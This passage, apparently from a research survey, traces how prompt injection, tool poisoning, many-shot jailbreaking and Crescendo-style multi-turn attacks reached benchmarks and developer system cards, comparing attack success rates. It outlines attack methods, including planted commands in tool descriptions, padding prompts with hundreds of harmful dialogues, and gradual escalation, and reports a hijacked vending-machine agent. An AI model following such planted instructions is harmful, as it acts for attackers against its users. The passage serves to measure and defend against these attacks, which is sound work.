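Damianakis and Psounis count a mechanism as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. By that rule, each of the four benchmarks covers two to four of the six mechanisms, but the rule can overstate coverage in small benchmarks. AgentDojo's 8% for disguised wording is three templates out of 36, and AgentDyn's 9% is one out of eleven. Even ASB, with 2,000 templates, covers only two mechanisms.

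Disguised wording is the most important gap, because 69% of the competition entries used it and the benchmarks barely test it. Invented situations are absent from all four benchmarks, but competitors rarely used them either. Popularity is weak evidence that an attack works, since only about 2% of the distinct entries to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their goal. By design, PIAtlas does not cover how the text reaches the model, though Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that delivery was decisive in many real incidents, such as when a command was hidden in a web page's code.

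The benchmark delay looks shorter than it is when a benchmark covers an attack in name only. For example, the delay for prompt injection nominally ends when the first general benchmark includes it, even if that benchmark tests two mechanisms and an attacker uses a third. Damianakis and Psounis suggest that every benchmark publish its own column of figures like those above, so that readers can date each mechanism separately.

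### Keeping a benchmark current

A benchmark also goes out of date after release. This happened with datasets used to test intrusion detection software, which looks for break-ins on a network. According to Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, some of these datasets stayed in wide use for more than a decade, although they were obsolete within two years of release. Abdelnabi and colleagues focus mainly on tests of how well AI agents find security flaws. They expect these tests to become outdated too, as developers fix the flaws, new kinds appear and models train on the published answers.

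One response is a benchmark that its makers can regenerate. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called JBDistill, which takes 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and runs existing attacks on four small open models to produce a large pool of jailbreak prompts. It then keeps the 500 that work on the most models. The compute-heavy search happens only once per edition, and every model tested afterwards gets the same prompts. The makers can produce a new edition by running the process again, with newer attacks or models if they wish.

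The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten models that were not used to build the test. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 18.4% for HarmBench's fixed set of requests. A comparison with 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool is more informative. Those succeeded 53.1% of the time, so selection alone added almost 29 points. A higher success rate does not always make a better test, because models' scores bunch together when most prompts break most models. The selected prompts separated the models slightly less well than the HarmBench requests did.

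Zhang and colleagues also built a second edition that shared no prompts with the first. The two editions ranked the ten models almost identically, ordering only about four of the 45 pairs differently. This is good evidence that a benchmark's makers can replace prompts that have leaked into training data without changing the rankings much.

But the new prompts JBDistill produces are only new instances of the classes its attacks already belong to. Someone still has to notice a new class, convert it and add it to the process, though Jailbreak Foundry could shorten the conversion. Together the two systems could keep a benchmark of text jailbreaks fairly current if someone keeps running them and checks the judge on each new attack.

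Each addition would also make scores harder to compare over time, as happened between the two MLCommons versions. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark like a consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that changes with what people buy. They propose keeping one stable set of tasks for comparison across years and adding a second set that changes as new threats appear. For attacks on language models, a developer could then report one score for the old attacks, to show whether a model had improved, and another for the new ones.

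## How prompt injection reached benchmarks and system cards

Prompt injection has two forms, which reached public tests at different speeds. In direct injection, the person using an application types instructions that override the developer's, for example by telling a shop's customer-service bot to forget its rules and write a poem. In indirect injection, an attacker plants the instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Direct injection became public in September 2022 and indirect injection in February 2023. Researchers had built several public tests of the indirect form by summer 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic published their first figures for it only in early 2025, about two years after the paper that introduced it. Some developers now publish figures with nearly every model, but readers can compare very few of them.

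### From a private report to a public name

Preamble, a security company, privately told OpenAI about direct injection on 3 May 2022. The attack became public that September, when the programmer Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter and Willison, on 12 September, gave it its name. Counting from the private report instead of 12 September would add 132 days to every delay. The public date is fairer for benchmarks, because almost nobody outside Preamble and OpenAI could have built a test before then, but the earlier date is arguably right for OpenAI's own reporting.

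The first dataset for testing prompt injection came after a delay of 66 days. In November 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt* along with PromptInject, a program that assembles test prompts for direct injection.

Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect injection on 23 February 2023, in a paper now titled *Not what you've signed up for*. Google credits Greshake and a team at NVIDIA with the term in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. The 2023 paper's main point was that an attacker no longer needs access to the conversation once an application fetches outside text. Its final version includes attacks on Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023.

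Someone could also treat indirect injection as a new way to deliver the September 2022 attack, which would add 164 days to the delays for indirect injection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to count the two separately, because it traces indirect injection to a change in how companies use models. A model that fetches data and acts on it can receive hostile text from many sources besides its user, and defenses built for models that only answer their users do not fully transfer to it.

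The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection first in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, released on 1 August 2023. A single entry covered both direct and indirect injection. The list came out less than eleven months after Willison's post and a little over five months after Greshake's paper, before any benchmark for prompt injection was widely used. It is a checklist for engineers and does not include a test.

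### Benchmarks, from reading a page to running an agent

In the game Tensor Trust, players wrote defenses for a simulated bank account and used direct prompt injection to try to break into other players' accounts. On 2 November 2023, almost fourteen months after prompt injection got its name, Sam Toyer, Olivia Watkins and colleagues published more than 126,000 of these attacks and two benchmarks built from them.

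For indirect injection, three benchmarks appeared in six months, each closer to a working agent than the one before.

BIPIA (Yi, Xie and colleagues, December 2023) hides an instruction in text that a model must read for an ordinary task, such as answering a question about an email or summarizing an article. The model only writes a reply, and the tester checks whether that reply follows the hidden instruction.

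InjecAgent (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, March 2024) tests models that use tools. In each of its 1,054 cases, the user makes a request that requires a tool, the tool returns a result containing a planted command, and the tester checks whether the model then calls the tool the attacker wanted. An agent built on GPT-4 did so in 24% of cases. The tool results are written in advance, so the agent never really acts on anything.

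AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024) runs an agent in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or messaging service, where its actions change the stored data. The benchmark has 97 user tasks across the four settings and a separate set of attacker's goals for each setting. It pairs each task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 144 cases for the bank (16 tasks and 9 goals) and 629 in total. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Because no language model judges the answer, AgentDojo avoids the scoring errors that affected the jailbreak benchmarks.

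It matters to check both whether an attack succeeds and whether the agent completes the user's task, because a model can resist every injection by not doing the task. For example, an agent that refuses to read email has an attack success rate of zero.

The first general benchmark to include prompt injection appears to be CyberSecEval 2, which Meta released in April 2024. It covers several security risks and tests both direct and indirect injection. The injection attacks succeeded in 26% to 41% of the tests, depending on the model. By the stricter milestone of inclusion in a general benchmark, the delay was 19 months for direct injection and 14 months for indirect.

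### The same benchmark with better attacks

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a test of how much AgentDojo's results depended on the attacks that came with it. The strongest of those attacks hijacked an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Institute staff and British government red-teamers then wrote new attacks specifically for that agent, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

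They also added goals a criminal would plausibly have, such as running code on the user's computer, stealing large amounts of data and sending tailored phishing emails. They repeated each attack 25 times, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The average success rate across the attacker's goals rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when success on any of the 25 attempts counted.

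Seven months after AgentDojo's release, a developer could have run it as published, correctly reported an attack success rate of 11%, and still greatly underestimated how vulnerable the agent was. AgentDojo's attacks were fixed, and Damianakis and Psounis later found that they use only a few kinds of wording. The simulated settings held up much better, and the institute kept them when it replaced the attacks.

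### The first figures from developers

Meta was the first to publish prompt injection results, in its July 2024 report on the Llama 3 models. It tested the largest model on a fixed set of direct and indirect injection prompts. According to notes on the tests by the blogger ocholuo, Meta used single prompts with no follow-up attempts, and the attacks succeeded at a rate comparable to that for other models. The result was for a downloadable model rather than a particular product.

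OpenAI reported on direct injection in its December 2024 system card for the full version of o1, under "instruction hierarchy", its term for which instructions a model should obey when they conflict. It first published figures for indirect injection on 23 January 2025, with Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the customer's behalf. Across 31 test scenarios, the injections succeeded 62% of the time with no protection, 47% with warnings in the agent's instructions, and 23% after training. Each scenario accounts for about three percentage points, so the order of the three results is more reliable than their exact size.

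Anthropic followed a month later with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose system card has a section on computer use, where the model looks at a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. The model blocked 74% of injection attempts on its own and 88% with its safeguards. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) warn in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* that the 88% comes from Anthropic's own test and would probably be lower against attackers who adapt.

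On 20 May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described its work on hardening Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection and recommended testing with adaptive attacks. Google appears to have first included prompt injection results in a model's main report in June 2025, in the Gemini 2.5 technical report. In those tests, attackers tried to trick a simulated assistant into leaking private information.

| Date | Event | Months since direct injection (12 Sept. 2022) | Months since indirect injection (23 Feb. 2023) |
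|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | PromptInject | 2 | |
| August 2023 | OWASP list | 11 | 5 |
| November 2023 | Tensor Trust | 14 | |
| December 2023 | BIPIA | | 10 |
| March 2024 | InjecAgent | | 12 |
| April 2024 | CyberSecEval 2 | 19 | 14 |
| June 2024 | AgentDojo | | 16 |
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3 report (both forms combined) | 22 | 17 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 card | 27 | |
| January 2025 | US AI Safety Institute's test | | 23 |
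| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator card | | 23 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | | 24 |
| June 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 report | | 28 |

The reporting delay for indirect injection is 17 months if Meta's combined figure counts and 23 months if it doesn't. All four developers had published something within 28 months.

When OpenAI and Anthropic released agents that could click and type, they published their first figures on how often prompt injection worked. Chatbots had been reading web pages for users since early 2023, and for two years those users had no such figures to consult.

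### Why Claude's figures do not form one trend

Anthropic has reported more on prompt injection than its competitors, and its best-known figures seem to show a sharp drop in attack success. In November 2025, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

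The three attack success rates for Opus 4.5 are consistent with each other. If every attack had the same independent 4.7% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 38% would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rate is close to that at ten attempts but far lower at a hundred, so some cases must have been very hard for the attackers however often they tried, and others fairly easy.

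The figure for Opus 5 comes from a different test than the one for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was tested on an earlier Gray Swan collection, apparently ART (Agent Red Teaming), and Anthropic reported results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Opus 5 was tested on a newer collection of indirect injections, the IPI benchmark, with results at 1 and 15 attempts. Gray Swan gathers these attacks in public competitions, so each collection reflects what people had thought of at the time and which models they were trying to break. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its metric for direct injection, on the ground that indirect injection matters more to companies. VentureBeat, a technology news site, agreed with the reasoning but noted that the change made year-to-year comparisons harder.

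The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 at 15 attempts must have been between 33.6% and 63% on the old test. A chart joining that rate to Opus 5's 2.0% on the new test would show a fall of at least 94% in eight months. Newer Claude models are probably much harder to hijack, since many tests point the same way. But the change of test affected the size of that fall by an unknown amount.

Results from the same test are a better guide. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces Anthropic's comparison on the IPI benchmark:

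| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | | 43.9% |

The improvement from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is a like-for-like comparison. It is much smaller than the apparent improvement from Opus 4.5.

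Benchmark results reported under the same name may not come from the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports a 15-attempt rate of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan IPI benchmark, while Anthropic had reported 20.0%. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic's selection was probably different. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model than the one it launched. The seven-point gap is larger than the 15-attempt rate of any Claude model in the table.

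### What each developer measures

How often prompt injection succeeds against a model depends heavily on its surface, the security industry's term for the kind of place where an agent works and encounters hostile text, such as a browser or a code editor. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, attackers failed on all 200 attempts. When the model controlled a graphical desktop and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the last figure to 57.1%.

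Meta also tested Opus 4.6, for comparison with its own model, and measured a one-attempt rate of 0.2% on both AgentDojo and ART. A customer could therefore find one-attempt rates of 0%, 0.2% and 17.8% for the same model, all from careful testers.

In May, after Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.8, VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection and found that no two had measured the same thing. Anthropic had tested tool use, coding, desktop control and browsing, with an attacker that adjusts to the model's behavior. In the browser test, professional red-teamers attacked 129 web environments with ten tries each, and 31.5% of the tries succeeded without safeguards, compared with 0.5% with them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one score, for known attacks delivered through connectors, the links that let ChatGPT read a customer's email or documents. Google's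 material on Gemini 3 described greater resistance but gave no rate. VentureBeat wrote that Meta had no card for a closed model and had tested only its add-on filters.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives prompt injection results for Muse Spark, a closed model, and for three competitors.

| Success on 1 attempt | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
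|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| ART | 6.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

This comparison is close to what VentureBeat said buyers lacked, which was one tester applying the same public tests to all four companies' models. Meta's own model came last by a wide margin, which makes the results more believable. Meta presents them as a baseline for the future, because the Meta AI product did not yet let the model act through a customer's connected accounts. Meta's next report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, also covers prompt injection in agents.

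VentureBeat's remark in February that nobody had quantified prompt injection before Anthropic's card is also too strong, since OpenAI had published its Operator figures a year earlier. But its main finding holds up. Once Meta's report is included, the disclosures of spring 2026 look like this:

| | Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
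| Where the text was planted | Tools, code, desktop, browser | Connectors | No test published | Simulated agent tasks |
| Attempts | 1 to 200, depending on the test | One score | | 1 |
| Attacker | Adapts to the model | Known attacks | | Public benchmarks |
| Measure | Share of attacks that succeed | Share that the model resists | | Share that succeed |

The choice between the two measures affects how a result looks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on connectors, down from its predecessor's 0.998. The change looks small as a score but large as a failure rate, which rose from 2 to 37 per thousand, or about eighteen times as high.

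The 0.5% figure for Opus 4.8 in a browser applies to Anthropic's own products, with all safeguards running. A company that builds its own browser agent on the bare model gets none of those safeguards, so the 31.5% figure is more relevant to it.

Secondhand reports can easily omit these details. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, highlighted a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding with Claude Fable 5, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, and added "200 attempts/scenario". VentureBeat gives the same 2.09% as a rate for single attempts. The two descriptions are consistent if Anthropic attacked each scenario 200 times and averaged over all attempts. But someone who read only Digital Applied's summary could reasonably take 0.41% to be the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds, which would mean a much stronger defense.

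### The reports of late 2026

Developers keep replacing their tests. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5's resistance to injection partly with a new benchmark. OpenAI dropped its connector test, along with an older one for search and function calls, because recent models scored too close to perfect for the results to be informative. It replaced them with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. Retiring an easy test makes sense, but readers now cannot tell whether the decline from 0.998 to 0.963 reversed in later models.

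OpenAI also added results to its GPT-5.6 system card after publishing it on 26 June 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarized the tests by GPT-Red that OpenAI added on 3 August. About 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in one of OpenAI's offices and got it to sell an item worth over $100 for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

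The update is one of the few cards to report a result for a single named attack, Fake Chain-of-Thought. The attack worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Its name suggests that it uses text imitating a model's own reasoning, as the attack by Ye and colleagues did. Readers can use a result like this to check whether a particular class of attack still works, which they can't do with an average over all attacks.

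The September system card for GPT-6 Astra has the strongest prompt injection results OpenAI has reported. In the GPT-Red tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, up from 96.23% of indirect attacks for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same section of the card reports that 8.5% of Gray Swan's indirect attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, about 40 times the 0.21% that succeeded in the GPT-Red tests.

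The results differ partly because OpenAI averaged the first over single attacks and counted any success among fifteen for the second. If every attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, about 3% of sets of fifteen would include a success, so the counting method explains only part of the gap. The attackers also differed. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test Astra, while Gray Swan's attacks came from outside the company. The 8.5% is therefore a better guide to how Astra would do against people whose methods OpenAI did not train on. It is still a large improvement on the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

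Models in one family can differ greatly in how well they resist indirect prompt injection. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's 99.99% against direct attacks but resisted only 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, Sol fails against indirect attacks almost fourteen times as often as Astra.

In under two years, prompt injection has gone from a few sentences about one product to a regular part of Anthropic's system cards, including the one that Mowshowitz reviewed in November. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and an earlier preview model on its coding and desktop tests. Resistance to indirect injection improved again in September, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

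Outside tests mostly support the idea that these attacks have become harder. Willison's page *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The evaluation tried 72 injection scenarios on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running in "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest models. If the attempts were independent, that would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But each scenario was tried about ten times, and repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result. Counting each scenario only once gives an upper limit of about 4% of scenarios.

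Within weeks of that result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. In the attack, the agent accidentally ran a malicious file from a downloaded archive. A reader of Willison's post objected that this was not a prompt injection, since the agent never followed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed. Both results can be true, because a low success rate for prompt injection covers only attacks that work by giving the agent instructions.

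### Tool poisoning

In the tests above, the hostile text is usually in something an agent reads while it works. Tool poisoning puts it in a tool's description. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a description of each tool it offers, and the model reads these to decide which tool to use and how. The tool's maker writes the description, so a dishonest maker can add a command to it, such as an order to read a file of passwords first and pass the contents along.

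The method helps an attacker because models tend to treat a tool's description as documentation, and the user may never see its full text. The model also reads all the descriptions together, so a poisoned description for one tool can change how the model uses another, legitimate one. Maloyan and Namiot list another variant, the "rug pull", in which a tool is harmless until the user has approved it and then changes.

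The security company Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning on 1 April 2025. Two benchmarks that included it came out that August, MCPSecBench on the 17th and MCPTox on the 19th. The benchmark delay was 138 days, compared with 301 days between the disclosure of indirect injection and the release of BIPIA.

MCPSecBench covers 17 types of attack on MCP systems, including tool poisoning. According to a survey by Maloyan and Namiot, more than 85% of these types worked on at least one of the platforms tested. This figure does not give the chance that a particular attack works on a given product. The survey's numbers also need some care, because its abstract mentions 42 attack techniques and 18 defenses, while its introduction mentions 31 and 12.

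MCPTox is narrower and more informative about this class of attack. It contains 1,312 test cases with poisoned descriptions, built on 45 real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. An attack can also fail if the model ignores the command or botches it, but the models seem to have rarely recognized the descriptions as hostile.

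Developers have been slower to report on tool poisoning than academics were to test it. OpenAI's September 2026 card, published 17 months after the disclosure, has no separate figure for it. VentureBeat lists tool use, coding, desktop control and browsing as the surfaces in Anthropic's May card, but not tool descriptions. Either company may have included some poisoned descriptions in its general tests of indirect injection, since a description written by a stranger is third-party text, but an average over thousands of attacks would hide a weakness to them. The reporting delay for tool poisoning will continue until a developer publishes a separate figure.

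## Many-shot jailbreaking, multi-turn attacks and fine-tuning attacks

To test many-shot jailbreaking, a tester needs one very long prompt. A multi-turn attack needs a person or another model to hold a conversation, and a fine-tuning attack needs a training run. Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, Microsoft researchers published the best-known multi-turn attack, and researchers at universities and IBM published fine-tuning attacks. Meta reported results on many-shot jailbreaking within four months of its publication. The first figures from a developer on fine-tuning attacks appear to have come 22 months after publication, and a major benchmark still left out multi-turn attacks after 30 months.

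### How many-shot jailbreaking works

Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, the model will usually translate the next sentence too, without any new training. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a prompt with invented dialogues, called "shots", in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. With enough shots, the model continues the pattern and answers.

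Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published on 2 April 2024, announced the attack and explained why it had only recently become practical. At the start of 2023, a typical model could process about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. A year later, some could process a million or more, enough for hundreds of dialogues.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, reports the full study. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five shots and worked consistently with 256. Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and about 128 shots were enough to make all five models adopt the unwanted behavior. That comparison used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, so it doesn't show that 128 shots would make all five give weapons instructions. They left out Google's models because Google did not provide the probabilities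 needed for the measurements.

The invented dialogues can be about different subjects from the final question. Examples covering many kinds of harm worked on a question about deception, while examples about discrimination alone did not. A tester can therefore reuse one varied collection of dialogues for many requests. But the tester first needs hundreds of harmful answers, which Anil and colleagues generated using a model without safety training.

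### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer after n shots. On every task they tried, the average followed the same formula:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as that answer becomes less likely. C sets where the curve starts, α sets how quickly extra examples take effect, and K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. The values in this table are invented. They use C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and apply to a single answer.

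| Shots | Left side of the formula | Chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

Each fourfold increase in shots halves the left side of the formula. The chance of a harmful answer barely changes at first and then rises quickly, so a tester who stopped at four shots would see almost no successes against a model that gives harmful answers more than half the time at 256. Testers can use the formula to detect the danger at lower shot counts, because the left side falls steadily even while successes are too rare to count.

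Researchers only partly understand why the curve has this shape. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia questions. They also derived power laws in a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came after it. Both results suggest that the jailbreak is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful examples, which would make it hard to block without damaging a useful ability. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) builds on the related idea that examples in a prompt act like a short round of extra training, each pushing the model a little further.

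Larger models tend to learn faster from examples. Anil and colleagues found that, within the Claude 2.0 family, many-shot jailbreaking needed fewer shots to reach a given chance of success on larger models.

### Earlier versions, early warning and the drop from 61% to 2%

Short versions of the attack already existed in 2023, when Rao and colleagues described "few-shot hacking" and Zeming Wei and colleagues studied an "in-context attack" that used a handful of examples. Counting from these papers would add months to every delay for this class of attack. A good reason to count from April 2024 instead is that, according to Anil and colleagues, standard safety training stopped the short version but not the long one. A developer who tested only the short version in 2023 would have correctly concluded that the model resisted it.

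Anthropic told other developers and academic researchers about many-shot jailbreaking in confidence before publishing it. The company argued that the method was so simple that someone else would probably find it soon. The early notice gave other developers some time to prepare, though Anthropic did not say how much.

In the paper's best-known result, a written warning before and after the prompt lowered the success rate of an attack with 205 shots about deception from 61% to 2%. Examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how much the warnings would harm ordinary use. Anthropic had put some mitigations into its products by the day of publication, but it didn't report the attack's success rate against the protected products, so the 2% comes from an experiment.

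Training worked less well. Anil and colleagues trained models on safe answers to attacks of up to ten shots, which raised C but left α almost unchanged. In the invented example, doubling C to 20 means the attacker needs 1,024 shots instead of 256 to reach 54%. That could be enough to protect a model that can't read such a long prompt. Anil and colleagues concluded that a lasting fix for other models must lower α or raise K.

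### Who tested many-shot jailbreaking next

Part of Anil's team used separate code to run the attack on HarmBench's harmful requests. The attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 more often than any of the attacks that came with HarmBench. This was a useful check, but it doesn't count as inclusion in a benchmark, because the people who ran it worked with the attack's inventors and HarmBench itself did not change.

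The first independent benchmark is hard to identify. *LongSafety* (2024) introduced a plausible candidate, LongSafetyBench, in November, seven months after Anthropic's announcement. LongSafetyBench has ten tasks that test safety with long prompts, but its questions are multiple choice. The model picks from four prepared answers, one of which typically acknowledges the danger but is still unsafe. Even a many-shot task in this format would measure which answer a model selects, while the original attack gets the model to write one.

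A different benchmark with the same name, *LongSafety* (2025), tests long prompts but not many-shot jailbreaking. It combines harmful instructions with long documents, and the failures it describes come from related material in the document or from the model losing track of the instruction. A model could avoid both failures and still copy a pattern of 256 harmful answers.

Meta published a result much sooner, in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a test built from Anil's description, in which a made-up chat history full of unsafe questions and answers is followed by an unrelated harmful request. The paper charts how often Meta's largest model gave an unsafe answer, with and without a separate safety filter, alongside two competitors' systems. The reporting delay was therefore under four months. It could be shorter still, since Google revised its report on Gemini 1.5, a model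 known for accepting very long prompts, in the spring of 2024.

Outsiders cannot repeat Meta's test because the company kept its prompts private and did not name the competitors. Meta also had no matching set of harmless prompts, so it couldn't measure whether the fix made the model refuse too often on this kind of input.

Meta had trained its models on examples of safe behavior after unsafe dialogues, and reported that this practically neutralized the attack even at 256 shots. This result and Anil's finding that training only delays the attack can both be right. If training raises C far enough, the attack may fail at every length Meta tried but still work at a greater length. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the same release, so Meta's training had not removed the underlying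 pattern from that model.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), an OpenAI paper, tested whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer. In its tests, many-shot attacks on OpenAI's o1 models succeeded less than 5% of the time on one set of misuse prompts and up to 25% on another. These figures don't count toward the reporting delay as defined here because they appeared in a research paper. They were also harder to find for a customer who looked only at the system card.

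As of September 2026, neither OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 had a separate section on many-shot jailbreaking. OpenAI divides its jailbreak tests into a fixed set of prompts and a set of multi-turn attacks. The fixed prompts come from attacker models that OpenAI instructed to break its earlier models. Some of these prompts may use many shots, but OpenAI reports the scores by area of risk, such as biology or violence. Anthropic, which discovered many-shot jailbreaking, also organizes its jailbreak results mostly by kind of harm, so readers can't tell from either card whether the 2024 attack still works.

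### Multi-turn attacks

Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn attack, appeared on 2 April 2024, the same day as Anthropic's announcement. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), all then at Microsoft, presented it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*.

The attacker begins with a harmless question related to the real goal, then refers back to the model's answers and asks for a little more each time. For one of the milder goals in the paper, a rant about inflation full of swearing, a tester might ask what annoys people about rising prices, ask for the complaints as a speech, and then ask for an angrier version. No single message looks dangerous, so a filter that examines messages one at a time has trouble catching the attack. Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree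 to a larger one. If the model refuses, the attacker can edit the last message and try again.

They tried ten goals by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with at most four attempts at each. They succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations, although in two of these a separate filter reacted to the finished answer. They then automated the method by having a language model write the attacker's messages. On a set of requests from AdvBench, the automated version beat several rival attacks, including many-shot jailbreaking, by 29 to 61% on GPT-4.

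Multi-turn jailbreaks are older than Crescendo. Russinovich and colleagues cite a dataset of two-message jailbreaks and an earlier method that writes all of the attacker's messages in advance. April 2024 is a sensible starting date only for attacks that build on the model's replies.

### Why conversations are hard to standardize

A benchmark maker can write a single prompt once and send it to every model, but in a Crescendo attack the second message depends on how the model answered the first. Russinovich and colleagues said this makes it difficult to build a fixed dataset of such attacks. They noted that all benchmarks at the time tested only single messages, and suggested that testers use the group's automated attacker instead of a fixed dataset.

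In August 2024, Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and colleagues published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study in which human testers tried to jailbreak defended models over several messages. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench's requests, while automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defenses. The study's dataset contains 537 successful conversations, with 2,912 messages in total. It is a useful record of what skilled people try, but if a tester replays a conversation against a different model, the later messages may refer to answers that this model never gave.

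Testers who use an automated attacker avoid that problem, but have to decide how long the conversation may run, how often the attacker may take back a message, and what counts as success. Studies of Crescendo have made these choices differently. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) and *PsychoPass* (2026) both used PyRIT, Microsoft's free attack-testing software, but with different limits. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) compared PyRIT with their own system.

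| Study | Most turns allowed | Retries after a refusal | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* | 10 | 10 per conversation | A model's judgment against written criteria |
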